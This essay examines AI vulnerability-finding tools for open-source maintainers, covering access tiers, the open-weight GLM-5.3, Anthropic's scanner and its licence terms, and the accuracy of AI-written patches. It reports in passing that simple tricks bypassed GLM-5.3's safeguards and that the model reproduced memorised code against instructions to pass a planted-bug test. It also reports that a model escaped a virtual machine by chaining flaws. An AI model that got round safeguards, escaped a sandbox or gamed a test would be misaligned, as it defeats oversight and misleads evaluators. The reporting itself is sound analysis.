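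Daybreak is OpenAI's larger programme for defenders. In September 2026 the company committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and technical support for recipients such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, noted that the more sensitive capabilities require additional verification. According to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, OpenAI was starting with US organisations that have limited security resources and had not defined which independent projects would qualify. Maintainers can apply through OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

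SiliconANGLE reported on two new tiers of the programme and on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI's engineers had used to find two serious flaws in Chrome. Customers may not use the model to look for weak points in production systems, and OpenAI planned to make participants log in with hardware security keys.

HAProxy's security team applied to Daybreak twice, and OpenAI rejected both applications without giving a reason. Tarreau heard this from others and did not say which tier the team wanted. The rejections came before OpenAI updated its checks, so a third application might go better. The rejections are still strange, because it is hard to think of a more obvious defender than the developers of a program that sits in front of many large websites.

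Over a similar period, the security company Escape announced that it had joined both OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for vetted users, and Anthropic's CVP within a month. Escape sells offensive security testing, so it probably found it much easier to show that its business was security, while HAProxy's team had to explain why load balancer developers needed a model that can attack load balancers.

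### Do the people who do the least work get the most access?

Tarreau thinks these schemes favour the wrong people, those "doing the least work". He argued that maintainers who apply as individuals get only Anthropic's lowest tier, while the higher tiers go to security professionals. He accused those professionals of making a business out of pointless reports and leaving the repair work to maintainers.

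Tarreau is right that individuals can apply only for Defense Access, but a maintainer's employer may be able to apply for Red Team Access as an organisation. HAProxy Technologies could do so if it had an in-house team of testers and could document its security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for a year. Someone who maintains a widely used library in their spare time doesn't have this option, and Tarreau said his complaint was mainly on behalf of developers without corporate resources.

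He is only partly right about who gets the higher tiers. Penetration-testing firms can apply for Red Team Access, but so can a bank's own testers or a government team. Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access without a new review, and they include the Linux Foundation, Google and Microsoft, which all pay people to maintain open-source code. So much of the strongest access goes to organisations that fix bugs, even if little of it reaches the person who has to write a particular patch.

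The evidence that Anthropic accepts from testing firms gives his complaint more force than he seems to have realised. A firm can support its application for Red Team Access with any one of four things:

- authority to assign CVE numbers
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a testing accreditation
- a recent CVE credit

None of these guarantees approval. But a firm can earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw that somebody else fixes, and the list has no equivalent for someone who has fixed hundreds. Tarreau already complains that security firms demand CVEs to compare themselves with competitors, and Anthropic has now given them another reason to do so.

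His claim that these firms leave the fixing to others is harder to check. He did not say how many of the incomplete reports he receives come from firms rather than from students, hobbyists or bounty hunters. Much of a penetration tester's work also never reaches an open-source project, because the client owns the system and has to repair it.

Some firms do more than report bugs. Cantina, a CVP member, says in its own announcement that its system writes a fix and then tries to defeat it as an attacker would. Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak that pairs security researchers with open-source projects. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, it warned that models can produce "a firehose of security findings" and wants to spare maintainers the work of sorting them. Patch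 the Planet is close to what HAProxy's colleague did with Mythos, and shows that a security firm can help a project when somebody asks it to.

Anthropic could do more to require this. It treats independent vulnerability research and disclosure as internal use, which every tier covers. A member needs separate approval to run the model for a paying client, and its staff must review all output before the client sees it. Anthropic's help page lists no similar condition for reports members send to open-source projects, so an unpaid maintainer has less protection from unchecked output than a paying client does.

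Anthropic uses tiers because security work is dual use. It therefore considers an applicant's work, whether it can verify the applicant's identity, who will ultimately benefit, and how well the applicant protects its access. Anthropic and the US government together conduct an in-depth review of every new organisation that wants Specialized Access. Red Team members have to promise background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. A volunteer with one laptop mostly can't offer these, and anyone who hijacked the volunteer's account would get a model that writes exploits.

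This is a good argument for keeping exploit development away from individuals, and Tarreau barely disputes it in practice. He wrote that most developers do not need to write weaponised exploits or break into running systems, which are the main abilities the higher tiers add. His real complaint is that Defense Access does not seem to work as Anthropic describes. If it reliably let maintainers confirm a bug, study its cause and test a fix, it would matter much less that penetration testers were allowed to do more.

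Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing also supports giving more to the people who write fixes. When it announced its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced risk enough. Todd consulted experts about the new tiers for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, and they also thought that repair was the bottleneck. Another hundred testers with Mythos would lengthen the queue of bugs waiting to be fixed. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help maintainers patch and scan their code, but the fund is starting with a few large grants, so most projects will have to wait.

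### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Tarreau found an alternative through a post on Anthropic's website. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. They reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same tricks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The post also acknowledged that defenders could benefit.

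After months of refusals, Tarreau thought this read like an advertisement for a competitor. He wrote that for developers in his position, a model that finds bugs and rarely refuses was "exactly what they want!", and he went to try it.

Z.ai had seen the danger too. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights, the files that make up the model, for two weeks of safety work and gave early access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. It also argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few companies with closed models. Baptista and Chen reported the objection that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.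 Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

When anyone can download a model, nobody can withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June. A maintainer who runs the model locally can also show it a confidential security report without sending the report to another company. But GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Most maintainers would therefore have to rent the model from a hosting company, and would still depend on that company to some extent.

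### What Tarreau's tests can show

On a first pass over HAProxy, GLM-5.3 found about half as many bug candidates as Opus 5.5. It also found at least one real bug that Opus had missed, and it was faster and cheaper. Tarreau guessed that running GLM-5.3 twice could make up the difference.

Whether more passes with GLM-5.3 would find the other half of the bugs depends on why it missed them. If each pass found a random half of the bugs, two passes would find three quarters and three would find seven eighths. But if GLM-5.3 always misses the bugs that require following a long chain of function calls, a second pass will mostly find the same half again. Tarreau seems aware of this problem, because he also wrote that he was trying to work out whether he could help the model find more complex bugs.

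A candidate is also only a suspected bug, so Opus 5.5's longer list could contain more real bugs, more false positives or both. Tarreau did not report how many candidates from either model turned out to be real. His firmest result is the one bug that Opus missed, which shows that a maintainer can gain something by running a second, weaker model even when the stronger one is available.

His other tests were briefer. He tried Large 4, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in the autumn with an emphasis on cybersecurity. He judged it at least as good as GLM-5.3 and, subjectively, somewhere between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. At work he also runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a local graphics processor, with "very satisfying results" and acceptable speed. He did not say whether he uses it to look for bugs or for ordinary programming. He had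 no opinion on OpenAI's models because he did not know how they handle this work.

Tarreau's impressions are useful to other maintainers of network software in C, and he can judge better than almost anyone whether a bug in HAProxy is real. But these are one expert's impressions from one program, so they can't establish how the models rank in general.

Several organisations have tested the GLM models more systematically. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had similar cyber abilities to Opus 4.6 from February. r3verii had used Opus 4.6 to find the missing check in HAProxy's HTTP/3 code. So about four months after Opus 4.6 came out, anyone could download a model of roughly the same ability, and it cost about half as much to run as the leading closed models of the time, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model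 accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5. In CyberGym's main task, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. The score is therefore a better measure of writing reproducers, which Tarreau badly wants, than of finding bugs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper's search for new flaws, in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed unknown vulnerabilities after people had sorted through them, or about one for every 84 crashes.

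Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had started to show this kind of ability about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

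Irregular also hid bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorised in training, which let it compare the altered code with the original. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

This trick does not help find the bugs HAProxy's developers are looking for. A real old bug is already in the version the model memorised, so there is no clean copy to compare it with. Tests with planted bugs may therefore overstate how well a model would do Tarreau's job. Irregular saw closed models use the same trick. Recent real flaws would make a fairer test. Somebody could give the last HAProxy release before 19 November 2026 to models trained before that date and see which find the three flaws announced that day.

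### Whether open models weaken the case for restriction

Fasano and colleagues write that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By that account, the head start that Anthropic wanted to give defenders lasted from 7 April to the end of August, a little under five months. A company that still blocks its own models from doing what GLM-5.3 can do gains much less safety than it did in the spring, because a determined attacker can switch models.

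It is less clear how many attackers have done so. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model in more than a month (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). His point is reasonable, but the lack of a named case is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used, and a model on the attacker's own computer leaves no records with its maker.

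Restricting access to the strongest models still makes a difference. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That many attempts would be ten tries at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If that was the test, newer closed models are well ahead, since even Opus 5 produced about twice as many exploits as GLM-5.3. Anthropic therefore still has a lead to protect when it limits exploit writing, though perhaps only for a few months at a time.

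Bug-finding is different because an attacker needs only one good bug, which may well be in the half that GLM-5.3 finds. HAProxy's developers need to find all of them, so the other half matters much more to them. Once attackers have a capable open model, a safeguard that pushes maintainers from Opus 5.5 to GLM-5.3 hinders attackers very little and leaves maintainers with bugs they could have fixed.

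## November 2026: Anthropic's open-source scanner and its licence agreement

Just after drafting his essay, Tarreau learned that Anthropic had started a service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers. He thought this was progress at last, until he read the contributor license agreement (CLA), a contract in which a contributor grants rights over submitted code. He thought it let Anthropic do whatever it liked with any software a developer put forward for scanning. He probably misread it, but maintainers have good reason to read the scanner's other terms closely.

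### What the scanner does

Anthropic launched the free service, OSS Scanner, on 8 October 2026, because it could not check its own findings fast enough. In six months its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years. Projects that enrol receive findings without waiting for human review.

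A core maintainer applies by opening a pull request (a proposed change) in the scanner's public GitHub repository. According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), the applicant must supply the address of the project's code, a contact, and a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for installing whatever the project needs and building it. Anthropic runs the scan without an internet connection. The AI agents use the resulting working copy of the program to test suspected bugs.

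The maintainers then get a bundle of reports by email. Each includes an explanation, a reproducer and, where possible, a proposed patch and the change that introduced the bug. In theory, this fixes most of what Tarreau disliked about the two batches of Mythos findings.

Anthropic uses much the same entry criteria as OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. It looks for established projects that many others depend on and that strangers can attack remotely, so HAProxy would seem to qualify easily. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least, while a library that two people maintain after work has to wait for Anthropic's human reviewers. This is true, but those two people would probably be worse off with a large batch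 of unchecked reports.

Maintainers can guide the scanner to some extent by advising it on what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would be useful, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). They can't run the model themselves, so Tarreau still could not make it examine one area more closely or try another approach to the same bug.

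Unchecked findings have no publication deadline, so maintainers don't have to rush to fix something that may not exist. But Cornelißen points out that a real flaw can also sit in an inbox with nobody following up on it. If Anthropic later confirms a finding by hand, it may start a 90-day countdown to publication.

### curl's 45 reports

Before the launch, penetration testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical by an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 good enough to disclose in the normal way, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Cornelißen noted that Anthropic had published nothing comparable for medium and low findings, which cause much of the tedious work in triage. curl's maintainers soon supplied some figures.

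Max Dymond, one of those maintainers, enrolled curl at the end of October. Early on 5 November the team received an automated email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner rated one of them medium and 44 low. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote about the scan on 18 November. He had filed the 45 as separate public issues over several days so that his colleagues would not get them all at once. The team's first verdicts were as follows.

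| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real problem. This matches Anthropic's expectation, as reported by Cornelißen, that more than 90 per cent of findings would be correct. However, vulnerabilities were promised in the email, and only about one in nine reports described one.

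Stenberg found the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. About 43 per cent of curl's other vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug, and Stenberg said 15 or 16 per cent of those after March were vulnerabilities. If that second share applies to all of the other reports, just under 60 per cent of them described a real fault. The scanner therefore wasted much less of the team's time on imaginary faults. Its timing was also unlucky, because curl's maintainers had recently decided to stop counting the most far-fetched problems as low-severity vulnerabilities.

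The makers of the cryptography library wolfSSL had a similar experience. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that 72 of the 74 reports they received (97 per cent) were valid and five (7 per cent) became CVEs, although Ouska may have meant something different by "valid".

The completely wrong report about curl shows why somebody has to read the patches. It had the issue backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A few of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the real bugs were still open after 13 days.

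No user had run into most of these bugs, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. He had earlier been more impressed by a flaw the scanner found, which Anthropic's launch post quotes him calling "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". That flaw may still have been fairly modest, since curl had gone about three years without a high-severity vulnerability.

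Tarreau rightly cites curl's experience as confirmation that the scanner is far from perfect. But he might value its results more than Stenberg does, because HAProxy's developers want to fix any bug that could affect long-term stability, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

### What a contributor license agreement is for

The person who writes code, or their employer, normally owns the copyright in it. A project that accepts a patch therefore needs permission to publish and change it, and some projects get that permission through a contributor licence agreement (CLA). Sourcegraph's *CLA* page lists the usual purposes: confirming that the contributor has the right to license the code, letting the project use, modify and redistribute it, and preventing the contributor from withdrawing the licence later or enforcing a patent against the project.

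Many companies copy the contributor licence agreement (CLA) form written by the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Google explains in its CLA guidance that the Apache wording is meant to give a company permission to use the code it receives and to bind the organisation that signs. OpenAI (2025) based its agreement for Codex on Apache's form for individuals.

Tarreau's quotations from Anthropic's CLA come from the same family. He objects to three sections.

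In Section 2, the copyright licence, the signer gives Anthropic, and anyone who receives software from Anthropic, a permanent, free and irrevocable licence to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute "Your Contributions". Tarreau asks how this could fail to scare away any open-source developer. The wording is standard, though. py-launch-blueprint's *Corporate Contributor License Agreement*, part of a template for Python projects, lists the same rights in the same order. The licence is non-exclusive, so authors keep their copyright and can license the same work to anyone else.

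Tarreau writes that Section 3, the patent licence, does the same for patents, and suspects that Anthropic wants companies either to give up their patents or to pay for a model. In the Apache form, the patent licence is narrower than the copyright one. It covers only patents that somebody would necessarily infringe by using the contribution, alone or within the project it was added to. This prevents a contributor from donating code and then suing the people who use it. For example, a company with a patent on a way of balancing traffic would not license that patent by contributing a Dockerfile, but would do so by contributing a load balancer that used the patented method.

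In Section 4, the signer states that they are legally entitled to grant the licences. That is easy to promise for a file they have just written, but Tarreau is right that hardly anybody could honestly promise it for a large open-source project.

### What counts as a contribution

All three objections depend on what "Your Contributions" means, and Tarreau does not quote the definition. He is right to be alarmed if it covers all the code that Anthropic scans, but the agreement is ordinary if it covers only what people add to the scanner's own repository.

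The *Individual Contributor License Agreement (CLA)* from py-launch-blueprint defines a contribution as original work that the signer intentionally submits "for inclusion in, or documentation of" the recipient's products. OpenAI's version covers work submitted to the Codex project. Under a definition like these, a maintainer who enrols a project would license the Dockerfile, the settings file and any later improvements to the scanner. The agreement would not cover the project's source code, because nobody submits it for inclusion. The applicant gives Anthropic an address, and Anthropic downloads the code from there as anyone else could.

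Anthropic doesn't need a further licence to scan that code either, because open-source licences already let anybody copy, run and study it. Section 4 also points towards the narrow meaning. A company that wanted rights over whole projects would gain little from a promise that one maintainer usually can't keep.

These are good reasons to expect the narrow definition, but they don't prove that Anthropic uses it. Companies edit the Apache form, and a few extra words about code "made available for scanning" would make Tarreau right. In Apache's own agreement, the definition is in section 1, just before the three sections he discusses, so it makes sense for a maintainer to read it first.

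Even under the narrow meaning, if a maintainer copied a build script or test program from the project into the scanner's repository so that Anthropic could build the code, the copy would count as a contribution. If a colleague had written the file, the signer would need the colleague's permission.

### One signer among 200 contributors

Suppose a project uses the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change its code, but whoever distributes a changed version must provide the source on the same terms. The project has 100,000 lines of code by 200 people, who each kept the copyright in their own work. One of them, who wrote 3,000 lines, signs the CLA and enrols the project with a new 30-line Dockerfile.

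| Code | If only files sent to the scanner's repository count | If all scanned code counts |
|---|---|---|
| The new Dockerfile | Anthropic may use it in any product | Anthropic may use it in any product |
| The signer's 3,000 lines | Anthropic has only the GPL | Anthropic may also use them in a closed product |
| The other 97,000 lines | Anthropic has only the GPL | Anthropic still has only the GPL |

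Unless an employer owns the 3,000 lines, the signer can grant extra rights over them, because the GPL does not stop authors from also offering their own code on other terms. But the signer can't license code that belongs to the other 199. To put the whole program into a closed product, Anthropic would need agreement from all 200 or would have to replace the code of those who refused.

Tarreau compares the agreement to a licence change that one person makes for everybody. Even under his reading, such a change would have no effect on 97 per cent of the code. The signer's own lines would be of little use alone, since they are probably scattered through files that other people wrote. The signer would be most at risk, having promised Anthropic rights that they did not have. The other contributors would keep their rights, though they might have to spend time and money defending them.

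By Stenberg's count, 573 people wrote the curl code still in use in spring 2026. If Tarreau's reading is correct and Dymond signed the agreement when he enrolled curl, Dymond promised Anthropic rights over the work of hundreds of other people. Stenberg's account of the scanner doesn't mention the agreement. He readily criticises AI companies, so he may have seen nothing unusual in it.

Tarreau wrote that several hundred developers seemed to have signed and asked whether they had taken legal advice first. Most probably had not, since people often sign CLAs to get small changes accepted. Signing without advice would be dangerous if one of the agreements did have an unusually broad definition.

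### Training and the service terms

Tarreau also suggested, without offering evidence, that Anthropic probably wants the code to train its models. The CLA would do little to help with this, because Anthropic can already download the code, and one contributor's signature would give it no new rights over everyone else's work. Whether open-source licences allow training is a separate question that the CLA does little to settle.

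Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic could train on their conversations, including their Claude Code sessions. A maintainer who uses a Max subscription to study a confidential security report therefore has good reason to check that setting, whether or not the project joins the scanner.

The scanner has a separate service agreement, which Tarreau does not discuss. According to Cornelißen, maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything, and must keep each report secret until they have fixed the flaw. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report and limits its total liability to $1,000.

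curl's maintainers do not seem to have followed the secrecy rule, since Stenberg published all 45 reports as open issues and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. Anthropic may have agreed to this, or may not mind when the flaws are so minor. He mentions no complaint from the company. For a crash in HAProxy that any stranger could trigger, secrecy before the fix would matter much more.

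A maintainer can pause the scans with a one-line change to the settings file, or leave the programme by deleting the project's folder from the repository. The copyright licence is irrevocable, so it would remain in force afterwards. If the definition of "Contributions" is the usual one, the licence would give Anthropic rights only to a Dockerfile.

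## What Tarreau asks AI companies to offer, and the objections

Tarreau wants to run a strong model himself and take each bug from first suspicion to tested fix. His essay sets out the steps, which Tarreau says several other open-source maintainers confirmed when he talked to them:

1. The maintainer picks an area of the code and has the model search it for possible bugs.
2. For each one, the model tries hard to write a reproducer that works on the existing code.
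3. In the same session, it drafts a fix, or preferably several, and explains why they would last.
4. The maintainer discards the false positives that these attempts expose.
5. The model writes tests to check that the fix broke nothing else, and looks for other bugs of the same kind.

He also says that most developers do not need weaponised exploits, or a model that breaks into running systems, moves between machines, gains extra privileges, or steals or tampers with confidential data. He adds that they do not need to spend their time sorting disorganised reports about arbitrary places in the code.

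Tarreau insists on existing code because a model can otherwise produce a misleading crash with code it wrote itself. To prove the QUIC token flaw, for example, an agent could write a small program that crashes when it calls HAProxy's token function directly with a bad length. But an earlier check might reject any network packet with that length, so the crash would prove very little. A proper reproducer sends the packet to an unmodified HAProxy.

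He wants the fix from the same session because the model's context still holds everything that led to the bug. Opus 4.8 had no such context when it tried to decode the Mythos reports. The search for similar bugs also makes sense for HAProxy, whose HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 code shared one of the November 2026 flaws. A request's trailers (headers that follow the body) filled a buffer, and the request then waited for space that was never freed.

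### What a reproducer can filter out

AI tools are far more likely to raise false alarms in C and C++ than in languages that protect memory, according to a CyberScoop article quoting Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer. They also tend to report the bugs users ask for even when there are none, which produces speculative reports. A reproducer helps because running it shows whether the program crashes, however confident the report sounds.

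DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs, including curl. The organisers had planted most of the bugs. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the teams' code and the competition records.

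The organisers based the scores on how much developer time each kind of submission would save or waste. A patch earned up to six points, a reproducer up to two, and a correct verdict on somebody else's warning up to one. A team could gain seven more points by correctly linking its findings about the same bug, or lose seven by linking them wrongly. This scoring is close to Tarreau's ranking, in which a bare report is worth the least.

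But a failed attempt to write a reproducer does not prove that there is no bug. The organisers sent out 13 warnings from code analysers, five of them false. Three teams judged the warnings mainly by whether they had a matching reproducer, which let them confirm real bugs but not reject the false warnings.

Requiring a working reproducer can also discard real bugs. One systemd bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each test once discarded a valid reproducer. No team managed to trigger two curl bugs that required several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. A maintainer who follows Tarreau's list would benefit from keeping a file of plausible bugs that the model could not reproduce, especially those that depend on timing.

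Three teams tried to patch bugs they could not reproduce. They limited and delayed these patches because wrong ones lost points. Two of the three, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, had patch accuracies of 32 and 23 per cent, against 84 and 79 per cent for the two highest-scoring teams. This fits Tarreau's argument, but the missing reproducers may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues trace the low accuracies to bursts of invalid patches on one or two programs, probably because the systems did not remove duplicates properly.

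### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Tarreau says of false positives that writing fixes "really sorts them out". That is easy to believe when a person writes the fix, because they have to work out where the bad value comes from and may find a check that already stops it. But a model can write a plausible patch for a bug that doesn't exist. For example, Anthropic's scanner recommended a change to curl that would have created the vulnerability the scanner described.

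A patch can be wrong even when the bug is real and the reproducer works. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted bugs from the final, with reproducers, to a 2025 version of Claude Code and to a simpler agent. Claude Code's patches for 53 of the bugs passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of those patches (38 per cent) to be wrong. The simpler agent's patches passed for 57 bugs, and experts judged 26 of them (46 per cent) to be wrong.

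Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw edges in the wrong colours. Another created a leak by removing a line that freed memory. In a load balancer that runs for months, a slow leak could eventually cause the outage the patch was supposed to prevent.

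The two highest-scoring teams got their error rates down to 16 and 21 per cent. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several reproducers, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review it. These results support Tarreau's request for several candidate fixes and more tests, though the best-placed team still got one patch in six wrong. Meta (2025) built similar checks into its benchmark for AI-written patches, which fuzzes the patched program and compares its behaviour with that of the developers' own fixed version.

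Newer models do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by the team that won the final, repeated the test in early 2026. The best agent correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs, and about 80 per cent of its patches were right. Claude Code had fixed 33 in 2025. The new test was run before Opus 5, so the best current agents are probably better still.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a more pessimistic figure. Only 26 per cent of the patches that models wrote from partly wrong information fixed the flaw without causing new security problems or unwanted changes. Trail of Bits and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* both dispute the benchmark. Flyingpenguin objects that the automatic grader was wrong about one time in three and that the study had no human baseline.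 Humans also write faulty patches: the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which a client could use to crash the server.

The 26 per cent figure is therefore not very reliable. But the setting is close to what happened at HAProxy, where Opus wrote patches from second-hand descriptions, and the result gives some support to Tarreau's wish for the session that found the bug to write the fix too.

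Maintainers will still have to review whatever the model writes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

Google already uses something like Tarreau's workflow on Chrome. One agent drafts several fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. It complains that Google didn't publish how many fixes broke something else, which is what a maintainer would most want to know before copying the method.

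### Patch the Planet

Of the programs AI companies offer to outside projects, Patch the Planet comes closest to Tarreau's list, but the projects don't run the model themselves. OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched it on 22 June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that finding bugs does not by itself protect anyone. Selected projects get a week of an engineer's time, and the engineer uses OpenAI's models to find bugs, sorts the results and submits fixes.

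According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 public issues across 19 projects in the first week, and maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests. The company concluded that the difficulty now lies in confirming bugs, rating their severity and writing patches that maintainers will accept, rather than in finding them.

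Giving a strong model freedom to run code also helped. The engineers told GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library but did not say how. In under a day it built a complete fuzzing setup, which Trail of Bits estimated would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. HAProxy's developers could use similar help to test QUIC, which Almond's auditors do not seem to have fuzzed.

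Neither of these two counts is dated, but Trail of Bits publishes a running tally, so the one with more issues is presumably more recent.

| | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 70 | 72 |
| Issues reported | 2,036 | 2,055 |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,357 | 1,376 |
| Fix awaiting merger | 213 | 207 |
| Fix merged | 466 | 472 |

Between the two counts, the engineers reported 19 more issues and the number awaiting a patch also rose by 19. Maintainers merged six waiting fixes, but the number of patches written stayed at 679. So even a programme with paid experts and one of the strongest models had written patches for only a third of the bugs it found. Maintainers had merged about 70 per cent of those patches.

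The backlog may be smaller than it looks. Trail of Bits includes reports closed during triage, some of which will never need a patch. Much of its published list also concerns one program, Scapy, which captures and builds network packets. Dozens of the entries describe malformed traffic that stops a capture, and one patch might fix several of them.

Maintainers who took part praised the results in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. One reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days and said the reports were better than any others the project had received that year, partly because the reproducers were correct. Another said the patches "only needed minor tweaks". Trail of Bits chose these comments for a page that invites more projects to apply, so unhappy participants are unlikely to appear there.

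Maintainers do not always need the patch. The developers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, privately received a set of well-described issues and wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. This matches Stenberg's experience at curl. If a company can provide only one, a good reproducer may save a maintainer more time than a patch.

The programme's obvious drawback is scale. Spending a week on each of 72 codebases would take one engineer well over a year, and there was already a waiting list after the first week. Under Tarreau's proposals, the maintainers would do this work themselves.

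### No safeguards where the source is supplied

At a minimum, Tarreau demands that safeguards not trigger while a model works on source code the user has provided. He finds it absurd for a model to write a possible fix, compile it for testing and then respond that it is not allowed to attack the code.

Anyone can download the source code of HAProxy, the Linux kernel or Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a literal version of this rule would let anyone, including attackers, ask for a working exploit against them. Trail of Bits gave an example of what such a request could produce when it asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine. The model escaped three times, and the third time it found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working exploit.

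Tarreau's own list suggests a narrower rule. A company could keep blocking weaponised exploits and entry into running systems, which most developers do not need, while allowing them to search for bugs and write reproducers, fixes and tests. Anthropic's written policy for Opus 5 is already fairly close to this. But Tarreau also calls the refusal of offensive tasks short-sighted, because developers can repair software after an attack reveals the fault. However, a repair protects only the people who install it, and an attacker with a working exploit can reach others before they do.

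The reproducer is still the hard part, because a test that crashes HAProxy can also take websites offline. Madhavapeddy (2026), a maintainer who had recently handled several security issues, wrote that agents can now build an exploit from just the rumour of a bug. If so, refusing to write a reproducer for a maintainer protects less than it used to, because an attacker with a capable agent can make one from a few hints. Maintainers would also have less time between the first rumour and the first attack, and each refusal would use up some of that time. However, attackers need a capable agent to do this, and a company that drops its safeguards would supply one to those who don't have it.

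Anthropic does not accept that defenders gain more from open access. A company post on open-weight models, quoted in the newsletter Forward Future, says it is "at least as likely" that broad access to capabilities will help attackers more. Neither side has measured this. For the steps on Tarreau's list, who gains more probably depends on how quickly maintainers can turn extra findings into releases.

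### A $20 subscription for public projects

Tarreau's larger proposal is a cheap subscription that would let developers work on public projects without the current restrictions. He points out that GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, has 225 million developers and 800 million projects. He would pay $20 a month for such a plan. He thinks Microsoft is well placed to sell it because it owns GitHub and the coding assistant Copilot, and has built some of its own models.

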